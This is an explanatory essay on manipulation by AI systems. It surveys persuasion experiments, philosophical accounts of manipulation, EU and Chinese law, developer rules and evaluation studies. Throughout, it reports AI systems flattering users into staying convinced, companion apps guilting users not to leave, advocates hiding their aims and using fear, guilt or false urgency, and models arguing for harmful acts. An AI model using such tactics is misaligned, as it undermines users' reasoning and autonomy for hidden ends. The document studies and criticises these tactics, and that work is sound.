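Together, the experiments suggest that a warm manner does little to make a new argument persuasive, while agreement helps people keep a belief they already hold. The best single test is an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone and approval separately. Approval moved people's sense of being right by about two points out of seven. A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference compared with a neutral, machine-like one, either alone or in combination with approval. Similarly, in the flood experiment, a warm tone didn't make arguments against the experts more persuasive.

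It is easier to persuade users by agreeing with them than by arguing against them. If a user has half decided to lend money to a friend, an AI system that argues against the loan has to give reasons that outweigh the user's own. A sycophantic system may only need to say "You know your friend best," which leaves the user's reasons as they are and can remove the doubt that might have led the user to examine them. Fact-checking would reveal little, because this kind of agreement doesn't depend on factual claims.

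Most persuasion experiments would not detect this effect, because they measure movement towards one position. If the user and the friend quarrel over the loan and each consults a sycophantic AI, both may become more convinced they are right and less willing to apologise. Their shifts are in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the average. Whether such flattery counts as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation.

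Warmth can still matter indirectly. If training a model to be warm makes it agree with false beliefs more often, that agreement will affect users even if the tone doesn't sway them. This argument combines two separate findings. Ibrahim and colleagues studied models without users, and Cheng and colleagues set up the approving AI in their experiments to take the user's side. A direct test would have people discuss their own quarrels with either an ordinary model or one trained to be warm, and then compare how many in each group apologise.

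## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence

People who call an influence manipulative usually mean that the way it works on someone wrongs them, even if it leads them to a good decision. Philosophers disagree about which methods of influence are wrong in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to convince her with reasons. He could make her feel guilty, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

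Manipulation also has several close neighbours. An AI advocate that wanted the user with £15,000 to make the loan could try any of these:

| Kind of influence | How it works | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that the listener can weigh | "Your friend has repaid every loan so far" |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear without removing any | Puts "Lend the full £10,000" at the top of a list |
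| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | "The law makes restaurants repay friends before banks" |
| Coercion | Makes refusal so costly that no reasonable person would refuse | "Lend it, or I'll send these messages to your employer" |
| Manipulation | Philosophers dispute this | "A real friend wouldn't have to think about it" |

Coercion changes a person's options. After the threat in the table, the user can no longer refuse the loan and keep the messages private. Manipulation doesn't change the options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", in the words of Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes. It overlaps with deception because manipulators often lie, but a guilt trip can work without false statements.

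Nudges are the hardest kind of influence to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term for subtle changes in how people encounter a choice, made to help them choose better. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if she says that 10% die. Defenders of nudges point out that she has to put it one way or the other, and a chatbot describing two options has to put one first. The encyclopedia includes a counterexample in which passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, we can still ask why a system put the full loan at the top of its list.

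### Bypassing reason, hiding the influence and applying pressure

One common definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. If this means that the target's reasoning plays no part, the definition fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya thinks about her guilt and his nagging when she decides. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the philosopher Moti Gorin (2014) describes a political candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes scripture so that religious voters will think he shares their beliefs. His plan depends on their reasoning that someone who shares their beliefs deserves their vote. An AI system that tells a worried parent "I have two little ones myself" relies on a similar inference.

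A looser version of the definition counts any non-rational influence on someone's thinking as manipulation, which is too broad. An employer learns almost nothing about what an applicant is usually like from the suit they wear to an interview, yet few people would call wearing it manipulative. We could widen "reason" to include sensible emotional responses, but then we would already need to know which responses are sensible, and we wanted to use the definition to work that out.

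Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, focus instead on whether the target can notice the influence. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) includes advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the psychological profiling of voters among its troubling cases.

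Researchers who study AI systems still use this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs, at least briefly, in everyday conversations about advice. The definition fits such systems well because they pose as advisers while advocating for something else.

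The account does not easily explain manipulation that everyone can see. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft, the philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a woman called Janice who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money, but instead of saying so, he spends the weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Barnhill concludes that manipulators prefer to work covertly because it makes success more likely, but that covertness isn't what makes their influence manipulative. Some philosophers reply that manipulators need to hide only their intentions. That fits Janice's father, who hides his real objection, but it doesn't fit a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

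Nagging fits better with a view of manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, since flattery and misdirection can work without pressure.

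### Trickery and indifference

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that the varied tactics of manipulation all try to make someone fall short of an ideal for belief, desire or emotion. On his account, people should have true beliefs and attend to the relevant ones. They should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

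This covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks until she gives in. He doesn't make her believe anything false, since she already knew what he wanted, but his sulking leads her to give his preference more weight than she should.

The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer accepts. Noggle models this on lying, since someone who says something false but believes it isn't a liar. Likewise, a racist who tries to arouse a baseless fear that he sincerely thinks is warranted isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle would condemn him for racism.

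Barnhill thinks this account is nearly right but too broad. If Janice's father had secretly given her ecstasy to make her agreeable, he would have impaired her judgement, but "manipulation" seems the wrong word for it. Barnhill also excludes simple lies and intimidation, as well as influence that makes people too selfish. Suppose an aide tells a president, correctly, that invading a country will get him re-elected. The aide encourages a terrible motive, but does so by informing the president about the president's own interests. Barnhill therefore adds the condition that the person must fall short of the ideals in a way that typically goes against their self-interest, or probably does on this occasion. She admits that some of these exclusions may look ad hoc.

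Gorin objects that a manipulator can use good reasons. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, I spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Everything you heard was true, and you had good reason to believe it. Gorin thinks I was still manipulating you. A manipulator cares whether a reason works, and a good reason may work better than a bad one.

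Gorin also says that Noggle overlooks manipulation meant to get someone to do what really is best for them. This objection seems less damaging, because Noggle's ideals apply to beliefs, desires and emotions along the way, and he says in a footnote that leading someone through a bad state of mind to a good one can still be manipulative. A nurse who terrifies a patient into taking the right medicine would therefore be manipulating the patient. The story of the planned lie is harder for him to answer. He could reply that the two months of good advice were part of one long attempt to make you believe something false, though no single piece of advice made you fall short of any ideal.

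The philosopher Michael Klenk holds, in the encyclopedia's summary, that a manipulator chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. On this view, the sound arguments in Gorin's story are manipulative because I chose them to win your trust. A friend who gave you the same arguments because you needed to understand something would be persuading you.

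In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk applies this to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not care whether anyone believes it, so deception doesn't describe them well, but a wish to reveal reasons doesn't explain what they share either. He used to call this fault "carelessness" but dropped the word because many manipulators plan with great care. *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses the same idea to argue, against the trickery account, that manipulators make people violate ideals only as a side effect.

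Perhaps no definition will cover every case. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that manipulation involves features such as deceptiveness, pressure and inhibited deliberation, none of which is always necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting and treats it as a fallback if her own definition meets too many counterexamples.

### Do only facts respect reason?

A simple argument appears to settle which of Aristotle's three appeals a decent adviser may use:

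1. Influence that doesn't work through reasons is manipulative.
2. Emotional appeals and appeals to character don't work through reasons.
3. So emotional appeals and appeals to character are manipulative.
4. Factual argument works through reasons.
5. So factual argument isn't manipulative.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 5 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 4. The same reasoning would show that cats aren't animals, because all dogs are animals and cats aren't dogs. To reach step 5, the argument also needs the premise that influence which works through reasons is never manipulative. Gorin's story of the planned lie is a counterexample to that premise, at least for anyone who shares his judgement about it.

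The first premise is also too strong, as the interview suit example showed. A chatbot that replies in short paragraphs and a calm tone influences readers partly by non-rational means, but these help them follow what it says. A better premise would condemn only influence that makes people respond worse to reasons. Massimo Renzo, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, defends a careful version of this idea. He holds that manipulators deliberately exploit people's ability to act on reasons to make them respond poorly to reasons.

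The second premise fails for emotions that fit the facts. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Sadness can make the listener attend to facts they may already have known. Noggle calls such influence non-rational counselling and doesn't think it manipulative.

Barnhill makes the same point with another case, in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should give it back, and she feels guilty and returns the money. He is as persistent as he was about Brazil and arouses the same emotion, but he hasn't manipulated her, because her guilt is appropriate and he thinks so too.

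Appeals to character can give reasons as well, because an expert's word is evidence. Suppose a mole has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dermatologist recommends removing 90% of dangerous moles and 10% of harmless ones. These figures are invented. If she recommends removing this one, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

A patient who can't judge moles has good reason to follow a dermatologist's advice, partly because the dermatologist is competent. If 5% of moles are dangerous and a speaker recommends removal equally often for dangerous and harmless ones, the recommendation leaves the chance that a mole is dangerous at 5%. A false medical credential is harmful when it makes people treat such a speaker like a dermatologist. It is less obvious what is wrong with the credential if the speaker happens to be as accurate as a dermatologist.

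The idea of a missing premise doesn't explain well why flooding someone with facts can be manipulative. Noggle counts it as manipulation to give someone so many irrelevant facts that they can't concentrate on the relevant ones. He also counts deliberately leaving out something relevant, as when charities collect for a good cause without saying that a very large share of the donations pays for overheads, including big salaries. Barnhill, borrowing an idea from Robert Goodin, imagines a member of Congress who gives a speech full of acronyms and unfamiliar government programmes, then holds up a chart with one red line pointing down and announces that the bill would wreck the economy. The confused audience gratefully accepts the only explanation offered.

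An AI advocate that makes 37 claims in a conversation may or may not be doing this. Its claims could be relevant, and a listener who knows that it is arguing one side can allow for that. The experiments on claim density can't show which is the case, because they didn't establish whether people weighed the claims.

Even the better premise leaves a problem, because people can be wrong about what their reasons are. Suppose the user with £15,000 believes that a friend must never refuse a request for money. "He's your friend, and he asked" will then seem like a strong reason to the user. A system that relies on it helps the user act on their values, but if the belief is false, it also exploits a mistake. Anyone who defines manipulation by its effect on reasoning therefore has to specify whether they mean the reasons people actually have or the reasons people think they have.

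### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

A different argument would let AI systems off altogether:

1. Manipulation requires an intention.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. So AI systems can't manipulate anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Noggle accepts the first, because he thinks a prohibition on manipulation makes sense only if people can tell when they are breaking it. Other philosophers think manipulation requires less. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it, perhaps without realising. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks this is manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it.

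Even if both premises are true, people can use an AI system to manipulate others, just as a swindler can use a letter. In the petition experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade people and to conceal that aim, so humans supplied the intention. A company that tells its chatbot to make departing users feel guilty couldn't defend itself by saying that the chatbot had no such intention.

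This reply works less well when nobody chose the tactic. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase purchases, votes for a candidate or time spent on a platform. It could settle on a tactic that no designer foresaw but that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The audit of companion apps had a similar problem, because it couldn't show whether the companies had asked for the pleas at goodbye. One could still blame designers who took too little care to prevent such tactics, but for negligence rather than for intending to manipulate.

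*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) looks at what training rewards. It distinguishes incentives, intent, covertness and harm, so one can ask about a system's incentives without first deciding whether it has a mind. To find them, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what. In a chatbot trained on users' ratings, one path might be:

reply → user's mood → rating → reward

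If replies can improve the user's mood, and a better mood raises the rating, the system has an incentive to improve the mood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that this incentive depends on how much power the system has. It is weak if the system barely affects people, but a system that can influence them with little effort will often gain by doing so.

The definition of intent can be similarly undemanding. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes one under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from a chance remark and doesn't require consciousness. A system meets this definition if it works out that a guilty user will keep chatting and then writes something to make the user feel guilty, so the second premise is false of that system.

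An incentive to change people's beliefs or behaviour doesn't prove that an AI system manipulates them, because the system may not have learned to do what its training rewards. Legitimate influence can also be rewarded. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results has an incentive to change what her pupils believe, and so would an AI adviser whose rewards depended on users making good decisions. To call a system's influence manipulative, we need to know how it changes people, as well as that it gains by changing them.

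Klenk rejects the first premise. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* argues that the algorithms that select posts for social media feeds manipulate users *because* they don't intend their methods to reveal to users the reasons they have.

If manipulation is any influence not intended to reveal people's reasons, and AI systems have no intentions at all, then a chatbot that explains compound interest correctly is as manipulative as one that begs users to stay. Defenders of this account need some sense in which the first chatbot does aim to reveal reasons. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* appeals to what a system optimises for, which can make its influence non-accidental without making it intentional. For example, a chatbot may give clear and relevant explanations because training rewarded them, or flatter users because training rewarded their approval.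 Real training combines several rewards, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed, so a single friendly sentence may result from more than one of them.

The argument that AI systems cannot manipulate because they lack intentions is a weak defence of AI products. At most, it shows that AI systems manipulate in a looser sense than people do, which some philosophers accept. Intention matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less to a user who wanted to sleep and is still answering a chatbot's pleas at two in the morning.

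### Five test cases

The accounts agree that Iago manipulates Othello when he tricks him into murderous jealousy, but they often disagree about AI systems. The table applies four of the accounts to five cases. "Speaker" means the AI system if it can have aims in some sense, and otherwise the people who built or instructed it.

| Case | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery (Noggle) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference (Klenk) |
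|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate fear about a real danger | No | No | No | Only if the speaker didn't care whether the fear revealed a reason |
| Thirty true but one-sided claims | Yes, if they make the user judge worse | Yes, if the speaker thinks the missing facts matter | Yes, if the user takes the speaker for an impartial adviser | Yes, if the speaker chose them only for their effect |
| Sound advice under a false medical credential | Yes, because the user reasons from a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes, because a false credential reveals no reason |
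| A companion app that pleads with a user to stay | Yes, if guilt overrides the user's judgement | Yes, if the speaker thinks the guilt is unwarranted | No, because the user can see the plea | Yes, if the app pleads whether or not the user has a reason to stay |
| Praise for a user who is in the wrong | Yes, if it stops the user thinking about their own conduct | Yes, unless the speaker believes the praise | Yes, if the user takes it for an honest opinion | Yes, if the speaker chose it to please |

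An account based on pressure would pick out only the companion app.

The false credential gets four yeses, although the advice is sound. The user may be better off for having seen a doctor about a mole, which suggests that harm isn't what makes manipulation wrong. According to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Barnhill might still object to calling this case manipulation. If the system simply lied about being a doctor, she would call that lying instead, though it would still be wrong.

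Klenk's indifference account differs from other accounts of manipulation in how it treats appeals to fear. Two systems could send the same accurate warning about losing £10,000, one because the danger is real and the other because frightened users comply. On this account, only the second system is manipulative. It would have no reason to soften its warning if the danger turned out to be smaller. But the two users may have made equally good decisions, so if manipulation is judged by its effect on the listener, neither system did anything wrong.

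The accounts disagree about whether sincerity excuses one-sided claims. An AI system acting as an advocate might leave out a true fact because it believes the fact would mislead the user. On Noggle's account, this is not manipulation, because the system is trying to lead the user towards what it takes to be the truth. On an account based on effects, the omission would still be manipulative if the fact was important and leaving it out left the user badly informed. On the hidden-influence account, the answer depends mainly on whether the user knew that the system was an advocate.

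The companion app's plea is the clearest problem for the hidden-influence account. People in the experiments on goodbyes could see the plea, and some resented it. A defender of the account could point to the company's hidden commercial motive, but the plea would still seem manipulative if the app announced "We earn more if you stay," because guilt about leaving a chatbot would be no more appropriate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation, which fits this case better than making covertness part of the definition.

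Undeserved praise poses a problem for Barnhill's account. She says manipulative flattery plays on vanity, gullibility or insecurity. But praising a user who has treated a friend badly makes the user feel less guilty and attend more to their own interests, which her exception for selfish motives would seem to excuse. The praise can still count as manipulative under her condition about self-interest if the user is likely to lose the friendship. The grounds for calling it manipulative are weaker if only the friend suffers, even though the speaker has led the user to the same mistaken opinion.

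These accounts disagree because each focuses on a different feature of influence, so each needs different evidence. To learn whether an influence made people reason worse, researchers can compare their judgements with those of a control group. To learn whether it depended on secrecy, they can reveal it and see whether it still works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* explores this second approach with an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation. If people still gave in to a guilt trip after the interface had pointed it out, it would no longer count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, but it still could under the trickery account. To test for indifference, researchers must change the facts and check whether the system changes its method, so a transcript of one conversation isn't enough.

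Even clear manipulation isn't always wrong on balance. In the encyclopedia's example, Irving, an interrogator, manipulates Tonya, a terrorist, into saying where she has hidden a bomb. Most philosophers would allow this. Many also think he should use an honest method if one would work, because manipulation still counts against what he does even when saving lives outweighs it. An AI adviser could offer a similar excuse for exaggerating the danger of drink-driving to a user who is about to drive, but it has honest alternatives. It could describe the true risk, which is frightening enough, and offer to help find a taxi.

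## How laws, developers and tests draw the line

Courts and developers can't leave the definition of manipulation open, as philosophers can. A court has to rule on a particular product, and a developer has to decide what to train a model to do, so both need a definition they can apply to the evidence they have. They usually rely on criteria that are easier to establish than wrongful influence, such as serious harm, the kind of service or the topic of the argument, but each of these misses some manipulation.

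### The EU prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some manipulative AI systems. A system breaks the law only if all four elements of the ban are present. The example in the table is an AI advocate for lending, run by a company that earns commission on private loans.

| Element | What the law requires | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | It says the law makes restaurants repay friends before banks |
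| Material distortion | The objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially | The user makes a loan they would have refused |
| Impaired decision | The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | The user can't judge the risk of losing the money |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | The user loses £10,000 of their £15,000 |

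Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people can't consciously perceive, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Under Recital 29, part of the law's explanatory preamble, manipulative techniques include those that people notice but can't control or resist. A companion app that pleads with a user not to leave could therefore qualify as manipulative, although it doesn't under the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence.

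Despite the word "purposefully", the ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. An effect on behaviour is enough, and recital 29 doesn't require an intention to cause harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, for example because human ratings reward them. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody asked for the behaviour.

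Ordinary persuasion remains legal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that, to be prohibited, a distortion of behaviour has to go beyond "lawful persuasion". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says such persuasion stays within the bounds of transparency and respect for individual autonomy. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that the system is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. One example is a system that makes recommendations by a transparent method and lets users control them. The AI advocates in the petition experiments concealed their aim, so they would fail this test, but they would break the law only if signing a petition did someone significant harm.

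The requirement of significant harm excludes most cases from the ban. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Few philosophers would say that a good result makes subliminal influence unobjectionable. A companion app that briefly delays a user from leaving would also fall outside the ban, at least the first time, though recital 29 includes harms that build up over time.

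The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since 2 August 2025 national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published the guidelines in draft in February 2025 and in final form on 29 July. They are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) notes of the draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

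### China's rules on human-like services

China's newest rules apply to a type of AI service, whatever technique it uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) on 10 April, and the measures came into force on 15 July. Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China.

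The word "continuing" makes the rules narrower than the Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025, which covered emotional interaction in general. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives customer-service systems as an example of what the rules exclude. The rules would probably not cover an ordinary assistant that made the user feel guilty about refusing the loan either, though they cover a companion app even when it behaves well.

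Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Article 13 as requiring providers to identify risks to their users' safety and respond promptly. Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave. This is directly relevant to companion apps that resist a goodbye, but it may not stop them, because a user who reads "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" can still close the app with one tap.

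The law seems aimed mainly at attachment. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services, and Latham & Watkins list measures against addiction and stronger protection for minors and elderly people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the rules identify vulnerable groups too simply and should also consider a user's mental state. They add that the rules need clearer definitions and should specify the duties of companies that provide a service only indirectly.

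### The rules developers write for their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. It also instructs the models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI published a further version that December.

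OpenAI allows its models to write persuasive political content for a general audience, but not content designed to manipulate particular people or groups. Personal data added very little to persuasion in the experiments, so a campaign could follow this rule and keep nearly all its influence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) lists being non-manipulative as one part of honesty. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and arguments, and with appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat this as a warning sign. The document therefore treats secrecy as evidence of manipulation rather than part of its definition. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, which rules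 out a plea designed to keep someone chatting.

Both companies let a model argue a side on request. Someone preparing for a debate can ask for the best case for a policy, and the model isn't lying if that case doesn't reflect its own view. The rules are therefore stricter for an adviser than for an advocate whose role the user understands. They are harder to apply when the model is advocating for a company but the user thinks it is an adviser. Anthropic's document forbids manipulating users against their interests, even at the request of the company deploying the model, but a lender deploying it would say that its loans are in the user's interest.

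Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models' replies with developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against an earlier set of Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's. Scores were lower on some rules, such as avoiding political manipulation. The scores may be too high because each developer's own model acted as the judge, and both models are now old.

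### Manipulation in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers on 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models "that could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts.

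Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, keeps this category and refers to misuse that could reasonably cause large-scale harm. The company runs "early warning" tests to see how close a model is to a critical level of ability. If a model reaches that level, the company must judge that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. The new version also added lower thresholds for some other risks, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory".

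The category covers misuse, where somebody sets out to use the model for harm. It would exclude a model that learned to flatter millions of people because they rated flattery highly, even if that model changed more decisions than any propagandist.

The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework (December 2023), tracked persuasion as a severe risk. In Version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI stopped tracking it there and left it to the *Model Spec*, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The evidence partly supports this choice, since the measured effects are moderate, fade over months and show no obvious point at which persuasion becomes catastrophic. But under Version 2, no result in a persuasion test would by itself require OpenAI to delay a release.

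### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

A model's attempts to manipulate people can fail, and a model can also change people's minds without manipulating them. Testers can look for attempts by reading what a model writes, but they need human participants to measure whether those attempts succeed.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat an attempt at manipulation as harmful in itself because it undermines someone's reasoning, and they treat bad decisions as a separate harm. They tested for both in experiments whose measures included petition signing and investment. One version of their advocate, Gemini 3 Pro, was told to use manipulative tactics, while the other was given only a hidden goal and told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The control group read one-sided cards.

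An LLM judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- maligning an outside group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the advocate with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other.

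The researchers also tested an adviser, though only with simulated users. When told to help the user reach a decision, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the advocate given only a goal and 64.5% for the advocate told to manipulate. Having a side to argue seems to produce much of the manipulation, even without instructions to manipulate. These rates may not apply to real users, since both advocates used tactics more than twice as often with simulated users as with real ones.

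The next table shows how often participants switched sides when the material argued against their initial view. The percentages come from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Advocate with only a goal | Advocate told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the share of replies containing a tactic more than tripled under the instruction to manipulate, but the instruction made no detectable difference to how many people switched. The same was true of switching in finance. The instruction did make a detectable difference in health, but the judge hadn't counted tactics in those conversations, so the study can't show which tactics mattered. The table also counts everyone who switched, including people persuaded by honest arguments.

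Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where people were not persuaded. Such appeals may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. People changed their minds more often when the model cast doubt on other sources or maligned outsiders. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so neither pattern shows cause and effect.

The counts are uncertain. The judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less, so the definitions are part of the problem. Deciding whether a fear is exaggerated requires knowing about the danger as well as reading the transcript.

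### Which conclusions a model will argue for

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured attempts at persuasion, whether or not the tactics were manipulative. It counted any content that appeared intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. An honest argument that cake is better than pie would count, so whether an attempt is harmful depends on its topic. The 600 topics ranged from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as torture.

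Each model had instructions to persuade a user who strongly disagreed. GPT-4o played the user and also judged whether each reply attempted persuasion. Its judgements matched the majority view of three researchers on 84% of a sample (Cohen's kappa 0.66), and four other judge models gave broadly similar results. Simulated users let the researchers test topics on which it would be unethical to persuade real people.

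Every model argued for the harmless claims. On the 100 most harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did in 59%. GPT-4o often encouraged acts such as violent crime, even though its safeguards made it refuse every request for direct help with them.

Newer models have moved in different directions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The researchers had earlier measured 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single figure for a model can therefore be misleading if the reasoning setting isn't given.

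All three models date from late 2025. The closest result for a 2026 model comes from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted a theory when instructed to. Near-total refusal on terrorism or torture evidently doesn't extend to conspiracy theories, where even Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refused only 15% to 20% of requests.

Tests that count manipulative attempts and tests that measure their success can also support opposite conclusions about the same model. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro made more manipulative attempts than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of changing someone's mind had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test had too few participants to show whether this was chance. They think the newer model is most likely more persuasive. The data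 are too imprecise to establish that, but because the test could miss a doubling, its result is also weak evidence that persuasiveness hasn't increased.

### A proportionate warning and a one-sided case

Suppose one system frightens the user who has £15,000 by correctly warning that the loan carries a one-in-five chance of losing two-thirds of their savings. Another system gives thirty true reasons to make the loan but leaves out that risk.

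| Rule or test | Accurate, frightening warning | Thirty true claims for one side |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed | Banned only if they mislead the user into a significantly harmful decision |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Allowed | Forbidden if the model is serving an agenda of its own |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed, because the fear is accurate and relevant | Forbidden if the model presents them as its honest advice |
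| Google DeepMind's framework | Not a severe risk | Relevant only if misuse could cause large-scale harm |
| Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics | Not counted | Not counted |
| Kowal and colleagues' test | An attempt, on a harmless topic | An attempt, on a harmless topic |

The Chinese rules would probably apply to neither system, since neither offers continuing emotional interaction.

None of the definitions rules out the warning, and the EU guidelines and Anthropic's constitution explicitly allow some emotional appeals. The distinction is harder to enforce than to write, because a judge who saw only the conversation couldn't tell whether the warning was accurate. If the real risk were one in fifty, the same words would exaggerate the danger.

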